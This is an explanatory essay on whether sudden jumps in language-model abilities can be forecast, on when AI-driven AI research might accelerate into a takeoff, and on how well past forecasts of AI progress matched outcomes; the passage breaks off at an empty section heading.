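In early 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that a model's performance on a particular task could change abruptly with scale, even though its general performance was predictable. A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. In one, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing on an exam covering 57 subjects, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

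Experts can misread performance that stays flat as models grow. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be at fault. They proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

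Some jumps may look sharp only because there were few models to compare. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three models' scores on three-digit addition: 1 per cent for the model with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent for the one with 13 billion, and 80 per cent for the one with 175 billion. The last model is more than thirteen times as large as the second, so these scores can't show whether the ability rose suddenly or steadily between those two sizes.

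Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the researcher's choice of score produces the apparent jumps. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers to sums, its progress looked smooth. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. By choosing suitable scores, they created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks as well.

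Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already giving the correct answers higher probabilities while their accuracy stayed flat, but this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. They also noted that jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where the lack of partial credit for intermediate steps does not obviously explain them.

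A smooth score can also be misleading. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain this with the Brier score in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options and the right answers are evenly spread. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100 per cent scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model does better than chance at picking the right answer.

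The choice of score explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all of them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found jumps on the 57-subject exam and on a test of common sense when they measured probabilities instead of accuracy. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, list other jumps that remain under continuous scores, including in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks.

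Even when a jump results from how a task is scored, users may still see a sudden improvement. A translation with 90 per cent of its sentences right is already useful, so an all-or-nothing score would exaggerate how suddenly translation became useful. But a 50-step calculation with one mistake may be worthless, in which case its user does go from almost no successes to a majority. This change is just as large for the user if accuracy per step improved smoothly, but knowing about the smooth improvement makes it easier to forecast.

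The date of the jump also depends on whether users can check the answers. If a model succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. Someone who can easily check all thousand answers automatically could therefore use the ability long before someone who has to trust the first answer.

### Forecasting from loss and finer scores

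One method is to look for the loss at which an ability appears. Du and colleagues compared models by training loss instead of size, and concluded that abilities emerge once loss falls to a certain threshold. In support of this method, Snell and colleagues found that models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights performed similarly on the same tests when their losses were equal.

A developer who knows the tipping point, the loss at which an ability appears, can use a scaling curve to estimate the compute needed to reach it. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.7, the best current model has a loss of 2.3, and the curve's exponent is 0.1. If the ability appears at a loss of 2.2, reaching it takes about 6 times the current model's compute; if it appears at 2.1, about 58 times. A small error in the tipping point can therefore greatly change the predicted date. Developers can also identify the tipping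 point only after some model has passed it, so this method is more useful to later developers than to the first.

Finer scores can give earlier notice if small models succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's success on some programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The forecast covered only problems that every model could solve at least once in many attempts. In the 50-step example, the smallest model succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so even repeated testing could easily miss the ability.

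### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, to try to forecast abilities that existing models did not yet show. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in its development, than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning examples move this point earlier still.

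They measured this shift in versions of a 3-billion-weight model saved during its training, and fitted the curve

E(D) = k × (log D)ᵃ + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the loss at which the ability appears. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when a model will manage without fine-tuning.

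On four standard benchmarks, the forecasts were within 0.1 of the correct loss, and often much closer. In the example above, an error of 0.1 would change the estimate of the compute needed about ninefold. In the best cases, the method worked with models trained on a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a factor of four corresponds to about ten months' notice.

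These tests were retrospective, since larger models had already shown all four abilities. The method also requires suitable training examples, which are easy to find for school mathematics but may be scarce for an ability that no model has yet.

### Precursors inside the network

Another approach is to look inside the network for a change that comes before the ability. The best-studied example is the induction head. A head is one of the attention calculations that a transformer runs in parallel, and an induction head helps the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Szilard" followed "Leo" once, the induction head makes "Szilard" more likely after the next "Leo". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token (a word or part of a word) to each position. The induction head can then find the word that came after "Leo"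 and copy it.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as its induction heads formed. Previous-token heads formed first, so they may be a precursor.

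Researchers have found similar sequences for other abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a study in which attention patterns that track grammar formed before scores on a grammar test rose. In another, the parts of the network that retrieve facts formed during a period when factual knowledge was barely improving. These findings suggest that internal changes can come before an ability improves, but they don't show how much warning the changes would give in a large model.

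When induction heads form depends partly on choices that developers make before training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depended on how much text the model processed before each update to its weights, but not on the model's size. The training text also matters. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), induction heads in models of about a billion weights formed after roughly 6 billion tokens of one dataset but 20 to 23 billion of another.

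Two runs with identical settings can still differ, because training starts from random weights. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten such runs at each of five model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All the models with 160 or 410 million weights did, but at different times. When the researchers copied attention patterns from a model that had just gained an ability into the version saved shortly before, they recovered most of the ability. Crafts suspected a similar randomness in the timing of inventions, but he had only one history to study. AI researchers can repeat a small training run and measure how much the timing of an ability varies.

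### A forecast for each training run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when induction would appear in each run. Working alone with one consumer graphics card, Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random starting point. Howe prevented induction in the other 15 by training ten on text with no repetition and giving five only one layer, too few for an induction head.

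The alarm went off when the strength of the previous-token head passed a fixed level. Howe counted the ability as present when repetition made the right word about seven times as likely. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15 per cent of the run. Runs with earlier alarms almost always gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but went off only 50 steps before the ability appeared.

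Howe then set a fixed rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it blind on new runs with different settings. A later blind test used a revised rule.

| Test | What had changed | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Runs held back from the first experiment | Only the random starting point | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | A wider network and less repetition | 10 of 10 |
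| Second blind test | A new artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test (revised rule) | A new learning rate | 5 of 5 |

The forecast range was 300 steps wide, while the abilities in the first experiment appeared over a span of 1,750 steps. The rule was therefore clearly better than predicting the same date for every run, although the dates didn't vary much.

The blocked runs tested whether the alarm would go off when no ability was coming. None of the 18 in the first experiment and the first blind test set it off, but with so few runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 15 per cent.

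Howe designed a harder test with a language in which knowing the previous word was useful on its own. The simple alarm gave false alarms in all ten blocked runs, because the networks formed previous-token heads for another purpose. Howe had also specified a combined alarm that required an early improvement in copying too. It produced no false alarms in these runs and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. A precursor can therefore be necessary for an ability and still be a poor warning of it, much like Rostow's preconditions for industrial growth.

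The fixed delay also failed in some conditions. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability's appearance. Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84 per cent of the way from the start of training to the ability's appearance, and replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one. Under the revised rule, if the alarm came on day 50 of a training run, the ability should appear between about day 55 and day 68.

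These experiments are very far from frontier AI, since they cover one ability in tiny networks trained on artificial languages. Howe also checked seven public sets of models, with up to about a billion weights, and the precursor came first in all of them. But induction heads form after billions of tokens, while large models now train on trillions, so this ability appears very early in a modern training run. A company that trains one enormous model also has no set of identical runs for measuring the usual delay. Most abilities that worry governments have no known precursor.

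No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository before running the tests, but no outside body supervised this. Howe argues that public models can't test forecasts for individual runs, because they include only one run at each setting. But the models that Baherwani and colleagues used include ten, so they might allow a partial test. Their saved versions are mostly a thousand training steps apart, which would make it hard to measure a short warning accurately.

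### When the precursor also arrives without warning

Even when a jump has a reliable precursor, predicting when the precursor will appear remains a problem. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer model that had to copy the preceding token, the job of a previous-token head. With the usual form of attention, copying appeared all at once when the amount of training data passed a threshold, about 300 sequences in their main experiment. They found no measurable sign of it beforehand. With a simplified form of attention, copying developed gradually.

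Lavie and colleagues conclude that monitoring a model can't anticipate some abrupt changes, but their equations predicted the threshold well across different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. Theory can therefore predict a change that has no warning signs, as it did the critical mass of uranium. Their theory covers only a very simple network, and it concerns the amount of training data, not the progress of a single run.

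Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that researchers disagreed about how unpredictable these jumps are and could not yet tell whether new methods would make them easier to forecast. Howe's later results are encouraging for induction heads, but they don't settle the disagreement for larger models or more complex abilities.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "emergence". Krakauer and colleagues point out that, in the study of complex systems, emergence doesn't require a sudden change. Pressure, for example, is an emergent property of a fluid because it gives scientists a simpler way to predict the fluid's behaviour than tracking every molecule. They would use the term for a language model only if its new ability came with a new, simpler organisation inside the network. By that standard, a jump in a test score is not enough, and an ability that develops gradually could qualify.

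*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses another criticism, by Sheng Lu and colleagues, who argue that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is the use of examples in the prompt. If they are right, many apparently separate jumps may have a common cause, and forecasters could watch in-context learning instead of searching for a different precursor for every ability.

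### Abilities that nobody has named

All these methods work only for an ability that someone has already thought of. Finer scores need a test, fine-tuning needs examples, and the search for a precursor needs a known mechanism. Wei and colleagues point out that nobody knows the full range of tasks that language models can perform from a prompt, because developers don't train them on those tasks explicitly.

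An ability can exist for years before anyone finds it. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2022 researchers showed that its largest version solved many more reasoning problems when prompted to work step by step. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar jump in the addition of large numbers. Someone who had followed GPT-3's scores on ordinary prompts throughout its training would have missed this reasoning ability, because the jump came when people tried the new prompt and required no change in the model.

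A forecaster can at best estimate how often abilities that nobody has named will appear. In 2022, even the largest models did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. Counting how many of these a new generation of models begins to solve would give a rough rate. But people write tests for abilities they can imagine, so the rate for abilities nobody has imagined could be quite different. A developer may have good reason to expect a much larger model to do something new, and may know when its training will finish, without knowing what to test it for.

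## When AI speeds up AI research, and the signs to measure

The ability to do AI research is one that developers can name in advance and are trying to build. AI systems with this ability could set off a feedback loop in research, but this would lead to a takeoff only if better AI added research effort faster than further improvements became harder to find.

### When the loop speeds itself up

Epoch AI describes the simplest version of the loop. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let R be the research effort that goes into software. A standard equation for progress is

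growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, λ is 1. It is lower if they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software improves. If R rises in proportion to S, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, we can put S in place of R and adjust the constant:

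growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

The feedback strength, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up as software improves if r is above 1, meaning that λ is larger than β.

Suppose that β is 1. If λ is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent, so the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent more time than the last.

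| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

If r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years. Real software must reach some limit before then, so the equation can describe how an acceleration starts but not how it ends.

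The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference between them determines how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 7 per cent less time than the last, and ten doublings take 7.5 years.

An observer would struggle at first to tell the two columns of the table apart. Even with more than ten years of data, Ho and colleagues' range for the average halving time of training compute was almost ten months wide, so a change from 12 months to 10.4 would be much too small to notice. The difference would be obvious by the sixth doubling, but in the accelerating case nearly four years would have passed by then.

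### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compared the growth of research effort with the progress it produced. Chipmakers kept doubling the density of their chips about every two years, but by 2014 this took roughly eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort grew enormously, but productivity growth did not rise.

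These findings put r at about 5 for chips, because chip density grew about five times as fast as research effort. The same method gives about one third for the American economy as a whole. Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, but each increase in effort still produced a great deal of progress in chips.

Chips had a high r for decades without runaway acceleration because better chips did little of the research themselves. Research effort grew because companies hired more people, and it would not have grown in proportion to chip density if they had stopped hiring. A high r therefore matters for a forecast only if the technology also does much of the research that improves it.

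### Estimates of r for software

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1, the boundary value. They are quite uncertain about this value. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from two to three times a year, and one recent estimate puts algorithmic progress at ten times a year.

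Estimates for other kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, while estimates for image recognition are closer to 1.4. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

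If AI made three years of progress in one year, it would be two years ahead of the earlier trend, and ten years of progress in one would put it nine years ahead. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years substantial, so the central forecast of a software explosion, three years of progress in one, would fall well short. Such an explosion could still be very dangerous, because governments would have a third as long to prepare as they expected.

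### What fixed computing power changes

Past growth rates may overstate what AI researchers could achieve without more chips, because companies added chips at the same time as people. If the stock of chips is fixed, and research effort depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 41 per cent. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 32 per cent longer than the last, and progress would speed up only if r were above 2.

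If β is 1 and researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which case is closer to the truth. Better software would also help by reducing the compute each experiment needs, though it would help less if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

### How strong the loop is now

Full automation has not happened, so we can't use r alone to judge whether AI research is speeding itself up today. To account for partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if the company added no people or chips.

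The measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Judging by how scores have risen with training compute, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. With r at 1, the product reaches 1 if each ECI point adds about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

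To see how close this is, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scored 16 points lower. Early studies found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI, and one found a loss. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That estimate probably overstates the effect, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

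The result is sensitive to r, which depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the threshold for other rates of algorithmic progress, under their assumption that research effort tripled each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7.3% |

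At a tenfold gain, 9 per cent would be enough and the conclusion would reverse. But a twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range in a 2026 survey of technical workers, is only about 4 per cent per point, which is too little in every row. The conclusion is therefore plausible, but a modest error in the right direction could overturn it.

The average since early 2025 may also understate how strong the loop is now. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them wrote in a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least confident about the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

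### Help from the rest of the economy

A feedback loop that is too weak to produce a takeoff by itself might still produce one together with others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field can help another, as when better software helps engineers design chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

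In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The simulation starts from more automation than any company has reached, so it is consistent with the finding that the present loop is too weak. It suggests that a forecaster who watched only software could miss an important part of the process. Davidson and colleagues also found that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion in growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

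The economic loop is probably weak at present. In the calculation above, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so other loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44. If extra output paid only for more training compute, each ECI point would have to raise output by about 7 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

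The loop could be much stronger for a single company. A better model brings in money for more chips, and AI companies' revenues have roughly tripled each year. But investors have supplied most of what these companies spend, so the loop also depends on what investors expect. Local opposition can slow it too, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

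### Accelerations that stop

AI may speed up some parts of research and not others, which would produce a spurt followed by a slowdown. Suppose that writing code and reviewing it each take half of a project's time. If AI made the writing ten times faster, the project would go 1.8 times as fast as before. Making the writing a thousand times faster would raise that only to about twice as fast, because people would still take just as long to review the code. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

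A spurt can also end because the improvements run out. If the low-level programs that run calculations on chips already achieve half of the possible speed, they can be made at most twice as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots in an orchard, following a common complaint that agents pick only low-hanging fruit. A company with such agents would make large gains at first, but might then make little further progress until it had agents capable of harder improvements.

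METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had already found most of the easy improvements. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent speedup took about 16 hours of human work, costing roughly $2,500. Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and a contest over a small model may be a poor guide to work on large ones, but this is one of the few tests outside AI companies in which agents had to improve on people's best work.

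An acceleration might also be confined to certain abilities. Software can check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI systems can practise such tasks easily. They could become extremely good at optimising algorithms without getting much better at law or medicine, where data are scarcer and results are harder to check. Even a takeoff in AI research could therefore leave most of the economy largely unchanged, at least for a time.

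### Measuring research inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI research. One of its examples is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published study from its code and data. Models' scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. But reproducing a known result is only a first step towards original research, and once scores are near the maximum, the test can't measure further progress.

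Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies' own records.

| Sign | Reading | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude beat human researchers' decisions | 50% for models of 2025, 64% for a model tested in April 2026 | Anthropic |
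| Share of research compute spent running coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months, reported July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Typical daily spending on coding agents per researcher | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

Anthropic published its index of research automation in September 2026, and no update seems to have appeared by early October. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

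The index rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but it measures the share of work that Claude leads, not the speed of research. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35 per cent faster. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because AI-led work still takes time and people may have to correct it.

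Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, using its own AI to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. If the method stays the same, such ratings are more useful for following a trend than for comparing companies.

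Staff surveys also have weaknesses. Anthropic used one as evidence in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little information about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. A government that waited for the index to show work at AL5 might make the same mistake.

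The two OpenAI figures measure the inputs to research and are weak evidence of its output. The programmer Simon Willison guesses that the steep rise in spending from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra (Willison 2026). At $600 a day, a researcher would use about $150,000 worth of AI work in a year of 250 working days. Companies might be buying a great deal of extra research, or paying steadily more for each improvement.

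Spending could nonetheless be the most useful sign, if companies published enough about it. Cunningham and colleagues use older data to estimate that one extra ECI point is about as useful as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI researcher. On that estimate, AI labour would have to make up at least half of research spending, and perhaps nearly all of it, to meet the 15 per cent threshold. If algorithms are improving tenfold a year, a share of a quarter to a half would be enough. No company publishes this share, though some could probably calculate it from their accounts.

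They also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective but directly relevant to whether a shortage of chips could stop the loop. A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing power, though this would be expensive.

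Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns in *When AI Builds AI* that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. It attributes part of the difficulty to the patchy information companies choose to release. Better access to information would help with that part, but it would not show whether r will stay above 1 once AI systems have found the easier improvements.

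### Nordhaus's economic tests

A takeoff that spread beyond AI research should eventually appear in national statistics. The economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed ways to look for one in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a working paper published in its final form in 2021. He considered whether computing and AI might carry the economy past a point after which growth rises sharply and keeps rising. He thought the central question was how easily information can replace ordinary inputs to production.

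Nordhaus's first test is whether capital, such as machines and software, can readily replace labour, meaning that firms spend a larger share of their budgets on capital as it gets cheaper. The next three are whether productivity growth, capital's share of national income, and the stock of capital relative to output are rising. The fifth is whether computers and software make up a growing part of the capital stock, and the sixth is whether a growing amount of productivity growth is missing from the official accounts. Taking the tests together, he concluded that the singularity was not near.

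Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* brings three of these tests up to date for the United States and adds other measures.

| Nordhaus's test | Stanford's reading on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Left out, because timely estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth is rising | Neutral on both measures |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Strong evidence |
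| Capital is rising relative to output | Left out, because an explosion might eventually lower this ratio |
| Information capital is a rising share of capital | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on a third |
| More productivity growth is going unmeasured | Left out for now, for lack of regular data |

Of the other measures, interest rates and electricity generation give mild evidence of a transformation. Output growth, total energy use and two measures of how far machines and software produce goods without labour are neutral. Overall, the tracker has two strong readings, four mild and six neutral, and the Stanford researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

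The two strong readings are weaker evidence of an effect from AI than their label suggests. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data from before 2020, usually beginning in 1997, and simulate what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. A current value above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80 per cent as mild. An indicator can therefore score highly by continuing to rise at its old pace, and both strong indicators are continuing a rise that began long before modern AI. The researchers allow this deliberately, because they regard a persistent trend as evidence.

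Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each of the twelve indicators would have a one in five chance of giving at least mild evidence, so we would expect two or three to do so by chance. Six did, but several of them measure closely related things. Productivity growth is a better guide to whether an economic takeoff has begun, and it shows no break.

### Whether economic signs would lead or lag

The Stanford researchers designed the tracker to follow economic effects directly, and left out signs that might come earlier but are more speculative. Most of its indicators would therefore lag behind a takeoff in AI research. Averaging each indicator over a year adds further delay. If growth doubled in January and stayed at the new rate, the average would be only halfway to that rate by July. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, software efficiency would have risen by about 40 per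 cent by then.

Interest rates could move earlier, since they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. A rise in long-term, inflation-adjusted rates might therefore precede the growth. But rates also rise when governments borrow more. And investors can foresee a takeoff only if they have evidence of one. If that evidence exists mainly inside a few companies, most investors could learn of the takeoff as late as everyone else.

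Spending on computers and electricity might also rise before AI research accelerates, because companies have to build data centres before they can run large numbers of AI workers. But this spending is a better sign of investors' hopes than of whether AI is speeding up its own development, since companies would build much the same data centres for a boom in ordinary AI services. An acceleration that came from better algorithms running on existing chips would hardly affect this spending.

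## Which AI advances of 2021 to 2026 forecasters saw coming

One way to test foresight is to compare written forecasts with what happened later. Several research groups have collected such forecasts about AI since 2021. In the four cases below, AI advanced faster than the typical forecaster expected.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH by 30 June 2022 | Professional forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
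| Gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters and subject experts, 2022 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | Reached in July 2025 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026 | AI experts, late 2025 | 14% | 33% on an earlier problem set |
| Longest task done with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | AI experts, April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |

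### The right score three years early

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark of competition problems, set up a forecasting contest in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question by predicting the best scores each June from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH was then 6.9 per cent, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and just over 50 per cent by June 2025.

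Google's Minerva reached 50.3 per cent in 2022, roughly the score forecasters had predicted for 2025. Steinhardt (2022) notes in *AI forecasting one year in* that the result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but the advance would have been just as surprising.

Steinhardt himself had thought the forecasters' prediction for 2025 surprisingly high, so they weren't unusually pessimistic. He paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the score in 2026, and it gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3 per cent. The contest forecasters also greatly underestimated progress on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, but slightly overestimated progress on recognising deliberately distorted images.

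A reader of Steinhardt's article suggested checking how quickly scores on other benchmarks had risen after release. The score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a missing word, had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year. Few people had tried MATH by 2021, so the low score on it was weak evidence of how hard it would be for AI. Progress on past benchmarks would have justified a wider range of forecasts, but could not have shown that MATH would jump next.

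Forecasts for the following year were better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the next MATH record, 69.6 per cent, was close to the middle of his range, and that forecasters on the website Metaculus did slightly better. But the Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Seeing one jump made some people better forecasters, though they also had a smaller advance to predict.

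### The mathematical olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events in general). FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in 2025.

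Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes for the gold medal and three AI benchmarks an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Better language models helped with all four tasks, so these poor results are not four independent failures. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

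On 38 questions about AI and other subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. FRI points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule, so the rule's success doesn't show that it would have predicted the gold medal.

An AI gold at the International Math Olympiad became much easier to forecast as it got closer. In March 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was November 2025, though only 15 people had answered. Requiring a publicly available model made the condition harder to meet, as the companies had not released the models that reached gold standard in July. By March, forecasters had seen reasoning models and knew that a Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold in 2024. They had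 a few months' notice of an advance that most forecasters in 2022 had thought very unlikely.

### Two recent forecasts

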